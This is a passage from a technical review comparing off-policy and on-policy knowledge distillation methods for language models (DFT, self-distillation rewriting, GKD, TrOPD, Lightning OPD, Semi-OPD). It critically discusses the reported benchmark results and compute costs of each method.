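The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the update treats the bracketed number as a constant.

Wu and colleagues derive this by rewriting SFT as if the student had sampled the responses. For a single reference response $y^*$,

$$-\nabla\log\pi_S(y^*\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}\big(-\nabla\log\pi_S(y\mid x)\big)\right]$$

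This looks like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact copy and an extra factor of $1/\pi_S$. Wu and colleagues blame that factor for unstable training and poor generalisation, and DFT multiplies by $\pi_S$ to cancel it. The algebra is correct, but their explanation is doubtful. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary SFT takes its responses from the dataset, so its gradient contains no such factor. The gradient with respect to each logit stays between −1 and 1, as it does for forward KL.

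DFT is better described as maximising the average probability of the reference tokens instead of their average log-probability, since $\pi_S\nabla\log\pi_S = \nabla\pi_S$. For a reference token with probability $p$, the gradient on its logit is $1-p$ under SFT and $p(1-p)$ under DFT. The DFT gradient is largest at $p = 0.5$ and vanishes as $p$ approaches zero.

The table shows the weight each method gives to a token in the teacher's text. The first two rows use the words from the arithmetic example, and the other rows are invented.

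| Token | Teacher | Student | SFT | Raw ratio | DISCORD | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "multiply" | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| "add" | 0.04 | 0.75 | 1 | 18.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| One that both models expect | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| One that is new to the student | 0.90 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The student most needs to learn "multiply" here, but both methods cut its influence by about 80%. A word the student almost never uses loses nearly all its influence, even if the teacher gives it a high probability.

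DFT also has a different target from SFT. Averaged over the teacher's possible tokens, it maximises $\sum_v\pi_T(v)\pi_S(v)$, which is highest when the student always writes the teacher's most likely token. If the teacher splits its probability 0.50 to 0.49 between two good words, a student that maximises this sum never writes the second. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that token probabilities had moved towards both extremes after training. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", which probably matter little in a proof.

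On mathematics the gains were large. Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath and averaged accuracy over five tests:

| Student | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

With weights based on the probability of the whole response, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 15.8, no better than before training, because the weights were so small that it learned almost nothing. With length-normalised weights, it scored 17.2.

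DFT did worse than SFT on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A student that doesn't know a fact gives the right answer a low probability, so DFT gives that answer little weight in training.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal across a wider range of tasks. It compared SFT with an objective that is essentially DFT, and which one did better depended on how well the student already predicted the training text. On mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the training tokens an average probability of 0.81, the DFT-like objective scored 36.5 and SFT 22.7. On medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.50, the two were nearly equal. On puzzles about words drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01, SFT did better. A developer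 can measure this average before training, using little compute, as a first test of whether to discount unlikely tokens.

In the same mathematics experiment, ordinary SFT that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 scored 38.2. The exact form of the DFT weight therefore seems less important than ignoring the least likely tokens. Some of those tokens may be noise, because many NuminaMath solutions come from scanned exams and web forums and went through automatic text recognition and translation. The gain might be smaller with clean text from a single teacher.

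### Having the student rewrite the answers

A developer can also replace tokens that the student finds unlikely, instead of discounting them. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They give the student each task with a reference response and ask it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide. The student's response replaces the reference in the dataset unless the task has a checkable answer and the student gets it wrong. The student then trains on this dataset with ordinary SFT, with only the task in the prompt. The references came from public datasets, but a teacher's responses could be used in the same way.

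Their main student was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which they trained separately on tool use, arithmetic and programming. Each table cell gives the score after SFT, then the score after SDFT. The target task is in bold.

| Training task | Tool use | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 |
| Tool use | **34.8 / 36.6** | 21.5 / 29.1 | 9.8 / 15.2 |
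| Arithmetic | 17.9 / 17.9 | **31.9 / 34.4** | 12.2 / 14.6 |
| Programming | 3.6 / 8.0 | 23.2 / 24.9 | **18.9 / 18.3** |

Rewriting kept the gains on the target task and usually reduced the losses on other tasks, although training on programming still reduced the student's tool-use score by more than half. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the rise from 13.4 to 15.2 means the student solved three more problems.

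The largest difference was in general helpfulness, which GPT-4 judged by comparing responses with those of an older OpenAI model. After training on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the student's win rate fell from 66% to 23% with SFT but stayed at 67% with SDFT. GSM8K's solutions are terse, so the SFT student may have learned to be brief everywhere. Yang and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples, and the student kept more of its earlier abilities as that share rose, which is better evidence that the rewriting itself helps than a single comparison would be.

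A later version, *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), rewrites reference solutions only for problems the student can't solve alone. Before training, the student attempts each problem ten times, and one correct attempt is kept as a cached student rollout. If all ten fail, the student sees the reference solution and makes ten attempts to explain it in its own words. If those fail too, the reference solution is used unchanged. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% of the roughly 48,000 problems ended up with the student's own solution, 24% with its rewording of the reference solution, and 16% with the unchanged reference solution.

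This data raised the student's average score on five mathematics tests from 23.2 to 30.3 with SFT and from 36.6 to 42.0 with DFT. Zhao and colleagues describe the DFT version as importance sampling, but they set the denominator of the weight to 1, which assumes that the source of the text gave every token a probability of 1. Rewriting combines well with DFT because it leaves fewer unlikely tokens for DFT to down-weight.

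Retelling closed much less of the gap than solving did. On problems the student could solve, the average log-probability of a response rose from −184 for the reference solution to −83 for the student's own. On problems that needed a retelling, it rose only from −281 to −259. The student's retelling stays close to the solution it has just read, so most of the mismatch remains on hard problems.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the student generating text with extra context, here the reference answer, and later having to work without it, as in off-policy self-distillation. They therefore trained a separate rewriter by reinforcement learning. A rewrite receives a reward only if its final answer is correct and another language model accepts its reasoning. The reward is higher if the original student, given only the problem, assigns the text a high probability, and if the text differs in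 meaning from other rewrites of the same solution.

They compared the methods on 50,000 mathematics problems. "Other" is the average on general tests with the mathematics removed.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B: maths | Other | Mistral-7B: maths | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Reference solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SDFT rewrites | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
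| Own solutions, then retellings | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

Here the two simpler kinds of rewriting gained less on mathematics than SFT did, unlike in the earlier experiments. The students and problems were different, and about a third of the simple rewrites failed the check, so their training sets still contained many reference solutions. The trained rewriter also learned from another 50,000 problems that the other methods never used, which gave it an advantage.

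One ablation supports the mismatch explanation. Without the reward for text to which the original student assigns high probability, Llama's score on subjects other than mathematics fell from 43.2 to 39.4, while its mathematics score hardly changed. Dropping the problems whose rewrites failed, instead of keeping their reference solutions, lowered the mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.3 and raised the score on other subjects from 43.2 to 43.7.

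Rewriting can also remove what the student needed to learn. On medical exam questions, SFT raised the same Llama model from 50.2 to 64.8, but SDFT raised it only to 58.5. The rewriter trained on mathematics reached 63.9 on these questions without any medical training, and general ability fell by 4% instead of 21%. Checking the final answer gives weak protection, because a student that has seen the answer can attach it to bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues' second check is meant to catch this, but they have not compared its results with human judgments.

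### Cost, access and missing prefixes

None of these methods needs the teacher to score text that the student wrote, so most of them work with a closed model.

| Method | Needed from the teacher | Work beyond ordinary SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DFT | Text | One multiplication per token |
| DISCORD | Text and the probabilities of its own tokens | One stored number per token |
| SDFT | Text | One student rewrite per problem, plus a check |
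| Own solutions, then retellings | Text | Up to 20 student responses per problem |
| Trained rewriter | Text | 38 GPU-hours to train the rewriter, 1.5 to rewrite 50,000 solutions |
| On-policy distillation, for comparison | Probabilities for the student's tokens | Student rollouts throughout training |

For the 630 million response tokens in the worked data budget, DISCORD's stored probabilities would take about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 484 gigabytes for the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position. Computing the ratio requires both models to split the text into the same tokens, or some way of aligning them. Training the rewriter is easier to justify if the developer reuses it for several subjects with the same student.

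In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues distinguish between the prefixes a model reaches and the tokens it chooses at each one. Reweighting teacher text can change the student's choices at prefixes in the dataset, but it provides no training signal at prefixes that never occur there. Filtering for correctness makes missing prefixes more common. For example, a teacher might start its solution to 5 + 2 × 3 with "add" 4% of the time. Most of those solutions would end in 21, so the filter would remove them.

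Rewriting adds new prefixes that use the student's own wording and order of steps. But the rewrites go through the same filter, so most of the new prefixes come from solutions without a serious mistake. The most direct source of prefixes that contain serious mistakes is the student's own unfiltered attempts.

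## Training on text the student writes

On-policy distillation supplies the missing prefixes, but it works only if the teacher can score them reliably.

### The on-policy algorithm

Developers usually start with a student that already writes coherent answers, then repeat these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a response to each from the current student.
2. Run the teacher over each response in a single pass to get its log-probability for every token.
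3. Compute each token's advantage, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. Update the student, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Discard the responses (DAgger would keep them) and return to step 1.

In symbols, the advantage is

$$A_n = \log \pi_T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) - \log \pi_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

The update moves the weights in the direction $A_n \nabla \log \pi_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$ and treats $A_n$ as a constant. Averaged over the tokens the student could sample at a prefix, this is a step that reduces reverse KL:

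$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\,A(v)\,\nabla\log\pi_S(v) = -\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)$$

In the arithmetic example, the advantages after "The first step is to" are −2.93 for "add", 1.56 for "multiply" and −1.61 for the third word. Weighted by the student's probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, they average −1.97, the negative of the reverse KL.

A single sample gives a much noisier update than this average. If the student writes "add", the update changes the three logits in the proportions −0.73, +0.59 and +0.15. This makes "add" less likely, but it also raises the third word's logit, even though the teacher gives that word a probability of only 0.01. Other samples from the same prefix correct this on average, but the later prefixes of a long rollout may never occur in another rollout.

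The update also leaves out each token's effect on the rest of the response. The exact gradient of reverse KL over whole responses would multiply each token's term by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case variance of this exact version can grow with the fourth power of the response length, compared with the square for the token-level version. A response ten times as long could have 10,000 times the variance instead of 100. Most implementations use the token-level update, despite its bias, to avoid this higher variance.

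### Letting the teacher write some of the text

In Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), the method of Agarwal and colleagues, each batch contains fresh student responses with probability $\lambda$. Otherwise it contains responses from a fixed dataset, which can come from the teacher or from people.

The GKD experiments covered news summaries, translation and school arithmetic. The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students were T5 models with 77, 250 and 800 million. Every student had already gone through SFT on the task. The baselines were SFT on teacher text, soft targets on reference answers, and two earlier methods that mixed fixed and student text. On-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as the baselines did on summaries, 1.9 times as much on arithmetic and 1.7 times as much on translation. In a separate experiment on general instructions,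 GKD raised accuracy by 2 and 1 percentage points on two test suites not covered in training.

These results are strong evidence for training on student text, but only for small models writing fairly short answers. Some baselines also trained on reference answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing teacher text with student text.

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, instead sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, because small students had started producing repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Their update for each token included the log-ratios of later tokens, which rewarded short and even empty responses until they normalised for length. Later methods mostly kept the reverse KL but dropped these later log-ratios.

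In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2024), the teacher replaces a student's token only when it looks implausible. The student proposes five tokens at a time. The teacher checks them in parallel and accepts them until one falls outside its own 25 most likely tokens. It replaces that token with one of its own, and the student continues from there. A weak student therefore trains mostly on the teacher's text at first, and on more of its own as it improves.

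This rule removes bizarre tokens but not plausible mistakes. In the arithmetic example, "Add" is the teacher's second choice, so it would pass, and the student would then train on the prefix that contains its error. A stricter rule would remove more of these prefixes. Speculative decoding, the fast text generation technique that inspired the method, uses an acceptance rule that reproduces the teacher's distribution exactly. Using that rule here would turn the method back into training on teacher text.

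Xu and colleagues report that speculative distillation, with about 1,000 training examples per task, improved a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student's scores over SFT by 42% in translation from Assamese, 230% in dialogue summaries and 160% in arithmetic. The advantage looks smaller on long mathematics problems. In a 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 28.2 on four competition tests with speculative distillation and 26.2 with standard on-policy distillation.

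### How on-policy training fails

Rollouts often grow longer as training continues. Zhao and colleagues measured their length for 16 teacher–student pairs. In 15 of the pairs, the student's responses were 7% to 113% longer near the end of training than before it, and some were longer than the teacher's. In one example, the task was to find the hundreds digit of the sum 1 + 12 + 123 + ... + 123456789. Before training, the student correctly answered 2 in 5,688 tokens. After 201 training steps, it found the same digit but kept revising it until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without giving a final answer.

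Longer responses also contain more text on which the teacher is a poor guide. Li and colleagues trained the same student under six different limits on response length, and limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Limits of 500 and 1,000 gave the student too few scored tokens to learn quickly, while at 10,000 and 15,000 the overlap between student and teacher dropped sharply late in training. The best limit probably depends on the student and teacher, since Zhao and colleagues found that a higher limit hurt a poorly matched pair and helped a well-matched one.

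Cutting every response short is not a complete solution. Zhao and colleagues trained students on the first quarter, half or three quarters of stored responses, adding responses to keep the number of tokens equal. Training on whole responses gave the highest peak accuracy, and using only the first quarter was clearly worse. Students evidently learn something from the later stages of a solution that they don't learn from the opening.

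The teacher can also give a high score to text that continues a mistake, as with "21" in the arithmetic example. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition is easy to predict. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a student starts repeating itself and the teacher assigns high probabilities to the repeated tokens, so the update does little to discourage them. They also found that the gaps between the two models' log-probabilities varied more at later positions, with more extreme penalties.

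Even when training brings the student closer to the teacher, the student can get worse. In one experiment, Li and colleagues took a student with 1.5 billion parameters that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its earlier version as the teacher, and it lost all its gains. They then tried a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to about the same level as with the first teacher. The two teachers evidently gave high probability to similar continuations of the student's text, despite their different scores.

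In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another case in which both divergence and accuracy fell. They trained Qwen-3 and Phi-4 students only on competition problems that the students currently failed, using five versions of on-policy distillation. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations. If rises and falls were equally likely, eight independent results would all go in the same direction 0.8% of the time, but these configurations share models and problems, so they are not fully independent. The same pipeline raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when training was not concentrated on failures. This counts against the idea that on-policy training works by correcting the student's mistakes. The student may need many attempts that are mostly right before the teacher's scores become useful.

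### Making the teacher's scores more reliable

One remedy is to compare the two models on more than one token at each prefix. Fu and colleagues take the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens, rescale each model's probabilities for those tokens to sum to 1, and compute the reverse KL between them. They also stop the student from sampling very unlikely tokens, which keeps rollouts closer to text the teacher can score reliably.

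A separate problem in their experiments was that the student and teacher sometimes split the same text into different tokens. For example, the student might split the marker that opens its reasoning into three tokens, while the teacher would split it into three different ones. The first token then gets a heavy penalty even though the text is correct. Masking such markers removes the penalty.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on mathematics and averaged its scores over five tests:

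| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2 |
| One sampled token | 36.4 |
| One sampled token, markers masked | 40.7 |
| Teacher's top $K$ tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher's top $K$ tokens, markers masked | 41.5 |

Masking alone recovers most of the improvement. Much of that gain comes from one small test, AIME 2024, where the student solved eight of 30 problems instead of three. Comparing more tokens adds about a point and makes masking unnecessary.

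Li and colleagues, however, found that comparing the models on one sampled token worked about as well as comparing them on the student's top 4, 16 or 64 tokens. Only using the top token alone was clearly worse. Random sampling covers different tokens over time, whereas the top token is always the student's most likely one and can change abruptly when two candidates have similar probabilities. Their teacher was a version of the student with extra reinforcement learning, so the two models probably agreed more than Fu and colleagues' pair did. A developer whose models share a tokenizer and already agree on most tokens has less reason to compare more tokens.

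TrOPD, which Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, changes the loss wherever the student's token looks unreliable to score. Each sampled token counts as trusted with probability

$$P_{\text{trust}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})}{\pi_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})}\right)$$

Trusted tokens get the usual advantage. For the others, the loss is forward KL over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. In the arithmetic example, "multiply" is always trusted, but "add" is trusted only 0.04/0.75 of the time, or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the student learns directly that the teacher would write "multiply", instead of getting a large penalty for "add".

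TrOPD also starts some responses with text from the teacher and lets the student finish them. The maximum length of this opening shrinks from a full response to zero during training, so by the end the student writes every response in full.

The next table compares TrOPD with standard on-policy distillation and with a version that caps large penalties. The first two rows average five tests of mathematics, code and science. The last row averages seven tests, which also cover instruction following.

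| Student and training prompts | Before | On-policy | Capped penalties | TrOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, mathematics | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.8 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, several subjects | 34.7 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, several subjects | 39.9 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 51.7 |

TrOPD performed best in all three settings, including one where standard on-policy distillation left the student worse than before. An ablation on three mathematics tests suggests that using forward KL matters most. The average score was 46.8 with standard training, 47.7 when tokens with very large penalties were excluded from the loss, and 49.0 with forward KL at unreliable tokens. Adding teacher openings raised it to 49.9, but Xing and colleagues list two different scores for that student on one of the tests, and using the lower one would cut this last gain by more than half.

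Using truncated forward KL at every token reduced the average to 1.4. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the truncation, which is plausible because Agarwal and colleagues got good results with full-vocabulary forward KL on student-written text.

### Lightning OPD: scoring stored rollouts once

In standard on-policy distillation, the teacher has to stay loaded throughout training because the student keeps writing new text. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, avoid this by storing the student's text and the teacher's scores. The method has two stages:

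1. The teacher writes responses, and a base model trains on them with SFT. Call the result $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes one response to each of a new set of prompts, and the teacher scores every token once. The student starts as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains on these stored responses.

The teacher's part of the advantage stays fixed, but the training program recalculates the student's part at every step. On stored text, the update therefore has a simple interpretation, because

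$$-A_n\nabla\log\pi_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) = \nabla\,\tfrac12 A_n^2$$

Apart from a limit on extreme advantages, training reduces the squared difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities at each stored token. SFT on the same text would make every token more likely, whereas this training makes a token less likely if the student gives it a higher probability than the teacher does. The updates shrink as the two probabilities converge.

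Under the strict definition this is off-policy distillation, since the text comes from an earlier student. Exact on-policy training would multiply each response by the importance weight $w = \pi_S(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, while Lightning OPD sets every weight to 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting difference between the two gradients is at most

$$G\,\sigma_A\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]-1}$$

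where $G$ limits the gradient of any token's log-probability and $\sigma_A$ limits the total size of the advantages in a response. At the start of training, every weight is 1 and the difference is zero.

The bound guarantees little once the student has moved away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the earlier two-token example, a modest difference in probabilities gave an average squared weight of about 50 after 100 tokens. The empirical evidence supports the method better than the bound does. Wu and colleagues observed that the student stayed close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the results were good. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and an 8-billion-parameter student with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

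| Student and tests | SFT only | Then on-policy | Then Lightning OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics | 47.6 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| 4B, code | 32.6 | 41.8 | 41.5 |
| 8B, mathematics | 50.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| 8B, code | 40.8 | 44.2 | 46.7 |

For the larger student, the second stage took a quarter of the GPU time of standard on-policy training. The method also worked on a student with 30 billion parameters, where standard on-policy training ran out of memory on a single eight-GPU machine. That student's mathematics average rose from 58.2 to 61.9 and its code average from 36.2 to 57.6.

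Both stages need the same teacher. SFT trains the student to write like the first teacher. If a different teacher then scores that writing, many of the penalties will reflect the teachers' different styles rather than the student's mistakes. In standard on-policy training, the student's new rollouts gradually adapt to the second teacher, but stored rollouts keep the first teacher's style throughout training.

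Wu and colleagues tested this by combining Qwen3 teachers with QwQ-32B. These are AIME 2024 scores after standard on-policy training:

| Teacher for SFT | Teacher for scoring | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 | QwQ | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| QwQ | Qwen3 | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| QwQ | QwQ | 62.8 | 66.5 |

With either teacher's SFT text, the student did better when the same teacher also did the scoring. Changing teachers lowered test results more when the rollouts were stored. For the 8-billion-parameter student, switching from Qwen3 to QwQ lowered the result by 3.7 points in standard training and 6.8 in Lightning OPD. Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that mismatched teachers bias the gradient, but the proof only sets an upper limit on the bias and does not establish that it is harmful. The test results are stronger evidence, although they come from one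 test with 30 problems. Thinking Machines had used mismatched teachers in its recipe, with SFT data from QwQ-32B and scores from Qwen3-32B.

### Semi-OPD: rollouts from the original student

Semi-OPD, by Zhao and colleagues, drops the SFT stage. An instruction-tuned student writes one response to each prompt before any distillation. The teacher scores the responses once, and the student trains on them with the same update as Lightning OPD.

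Besides saving compute, Semi-OPD beat standard on-policy distillation on 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs, with models from 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. The table gives some of the differences in average accuracy on four competition tests at the end of training. Both methods had the same limit on response length.

| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Semi-OPD minus on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
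| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 56.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Light-R1-14B | 72.0% | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 |
| Nemotron 30B | Nemotron maths expert | 89.3% | −0.1 |

Zhao and colleagues also report a gain of 13.6 points for the second pair, but that figure compares Semi-OPD at a 4,000-token limit to on-policy training at a 16,000-token limit. With equal limits, the gain is the 9.5 points in the table.

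Across the 17 pairs, the gain averaged over training had a correlation of −0.73 with the initial top-64 overlap. The pairs fall into two groups. All nine with an overlap below 64% did better with Semi-OPD, by 0.9 to 13.1 points at the end of training. For the eight with an overlap above 69%, the difference ranged from −2.6 to +1.5 points. Within the first group, a lower overlap did not reliably mean a larger gain, and the pair with the lowest overlap gained only 2.6 points. The overlap therefore seems more useful for sorting pairs into these groups than for predicting the size of the gain. Even this use needs testing on other models, since every student in the low-overlap group was a Qwen3 model and several pairs shared a student or teacher.

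This is probably because the stored responses stay short enough for the teacher to judge. During on-policy training, the student's responses drift into long stretches of self-correction, so the teacher scores more and more of that text. In 15 of 16 pairs, Semi-OPD also had a larger share of tokens that the teacher considered more probable than the student did. Training makes the student more likely to write those tokens and less likely to write the rest.

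Another experiment supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues switched students that had finished Semi-OPD to on-policy training. On poorly matched pairs, accuracy moved to the level that on-policy training reached from the original student, so the earlier gains disappeared. On a well-matched pair, the switch improved accuracy. The text used in the later training seems to have mattered more than the student's starting point.

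Fixed text alone does not explain the benefit. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's stored responses with the teacher's and kept everything else the same, results were worse on both pairs they tested. This is fairly direct evidence that student-written text helps, but the experiment does not compare against ordinary SFT, because the student still trained on advantages instead of copying the teacher's tokens.

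Adding SFT on teacher text before Semi-OPD also lowered final accuracy in their tests. They compared Semi-OPD directly with Lightning OPD, which includes that SFT stage. Semi-OPD averaged 39.8 against 30.0 for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and 57.4 against 52.2 for a 4-billion-parameter one. On the well-matched Nemotron pair, Semi-OPD scored 74.1 and Lightning OPD scored 73.7. These students already followed instructions, whereas Wu and colleagues designed Lightning OPD for base models.

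Semi-OPD needs a student that already writes usable answers, because the stored responses don't improve during training and weak ones affect the whole run. When the student was a base model, its stored responses were too weak, and Semi-OPD did worse than on-policy training with the same teacher.

All the training prompts were also mathematics problems. One student trained on them improved at programming too, and improved more with Semi-OPD than with on-policy distillation. But nobody has shown that the overlap ratio can guide the choice for general conversation or agentic tasks. In agentic tasks, a stored response also includes the results of earlier actions, so a student that has learned to act differently may soon face situations that its stored text does not cover.

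## Choosing between off-policy and on-policy distillation, or using both in sequence

Training on fresh student text takes more compute than training on stored teacher text, so a developer needs to know how much it improves the student. Two influential mathematics experiments supported on-policy distillation, and both started with a student that had already trained on teacher text.

### The case for on-policy training

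The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used both kinds of distillation for its smaller models. In one comparison, which Thinking Machines reproduces, the team started with a student already trained by off-policy distillation and continued its training in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
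| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On AIME 2024, on-policy distillation added 19.4 points and reinforcement learning 12.6. Per GPU hour, on-policy distillation gained about 15 times as much.

These hours don't include training the teacher. Qwen's small models learned from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B, which score 81.4 and 85.7 on AIME 2024 after their own reinforcement learning. The distilled student could therefore copy strategies that the student trained with reinforcement learning had to find by trial and error. The comparison is good evidence that on-policy distillation beats reinforcement learning when a strong teacher exists. It provides little evidence about whether on-policy distillation beats additional off-policy distillation, because it doesn't include a student that simply kept training on teacher text.

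In October 2025, Thinking Machines used off-policy and on-policy distillation in sequence. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on QwQ-32B's responses to 400,000 OpenThoughts prompts, which brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, covering some 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. On-policy distillation also narrowed the gap between fully trained students and those trained with LoRA, a cheaper method that updates a small set of added weights. The LoRA students trailed by 13% after supervised fine-tuning and by 6% after on-policy distillation.

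In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines trained the same base model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the trained model back into the base model. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates than reinforcement learning needed. It nearly matched the teacher even when all 5,120 of its rollouts answered a single prompt, so a shortage of prompts may matter less for on-policy distillation than for other methods.

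### The cost arithmetic

Thinking Machines never trained the student on more teacher text. It estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts, assuming the score would keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. The table gives the compute for each stage in units of 10²⁰ floating-point operations. The middle row covers the 1.6 million extra prompts.

| Stage | Teacher compute | Student compute |
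|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts, to 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| SFT on 1.6 million more, to an estimated 70% | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation instead, to 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The savings depend on which costs count:

$$\frac{15}{0.84+0.82}\approx 9 \qquad\quad \frac{15}{0.82}\approx 18 \qquad\quad \frac{34+15}{0.84+0.82}\approx 30$$

The 9-fold saving applies when someone else has already generated the teacher text, and the 30-fold saving when the developer has to generate it too. Thinking Machines puts the 9-fold saving nearer 18-fold when measured in GPU hours, because scoring text is easy to spread across many GPUs. Leaving scoring out of the compute count entirely also gives 18-fold.

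All three ratios cover only the step from 60% to 70%. If we also count the first 400,000 prompts, the purely off-policy route uses 61 units of compute and the route that ends with on-policy distillation uses 14, a 4.4-fold difference. The difference is 3.4-fold if we leave out the compute used to generate the teacher's text. The off-policy stage accounts for between 70% and 88% of the compute in the route that ends with on-policy distillation.

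The extrapolation could be wrong, so it helps to compare the gains from equal compute. The on-policy run used as much compute as SFT on about 175,000 more prompts with existing responses, or about 54,000 with newly generated ones. On the assumed curve, that extra SFT would have added 2.2 or 0.8 points, respectively, compared with 10 from on-policy distillation. Even if the curve were twice as steep, SFT would have added less than half as many points as on-policy distillation.

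A bigger weakness is that the curve comes from a single collection of QwQ-32B responses, and scores might have risen faster with better teacher text. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen3-8B scores 86% on the same test after off-policy training, though DeepSeek did not disclose how many prompts it used.

The teacher changed between the stages as well. Thinking Machines calculated costs for Qwen3-32B but used Qwen3-8B to score the student's text, which worked slightly better. Qwen3-8B is the post-trained version of the student's base model, so the two were probably well matched. Part of the 10-point gain may come from the new teacher. Fine-tuning the student on Qwen3-8B's responses would have tested this.

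### A controlled comparison

Piskorz and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They mainly distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, and they repeated the main experiments with Qwen2.5 models. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained a separate teacher for each task so that the student could learn something from it.

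Each student trained on 4,800 responses, one per prompt, in 150 updates. The experiments covered every combination of teacher or student text, forward or reverse KL, and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵, with three runs each. Both divergences used the full vocabulary, so every student received the same amount of information per token.

The best average accuracy over the three tasks was 72% with student text and 73% with teacher text. Forward KL averaged 71% to 73% across both text sources and both learning rates, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

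Results for the medical task, from the same experiments, show what these averages hide:

| Loss and source of text | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, teacher text | 68.2 | 62.8 |
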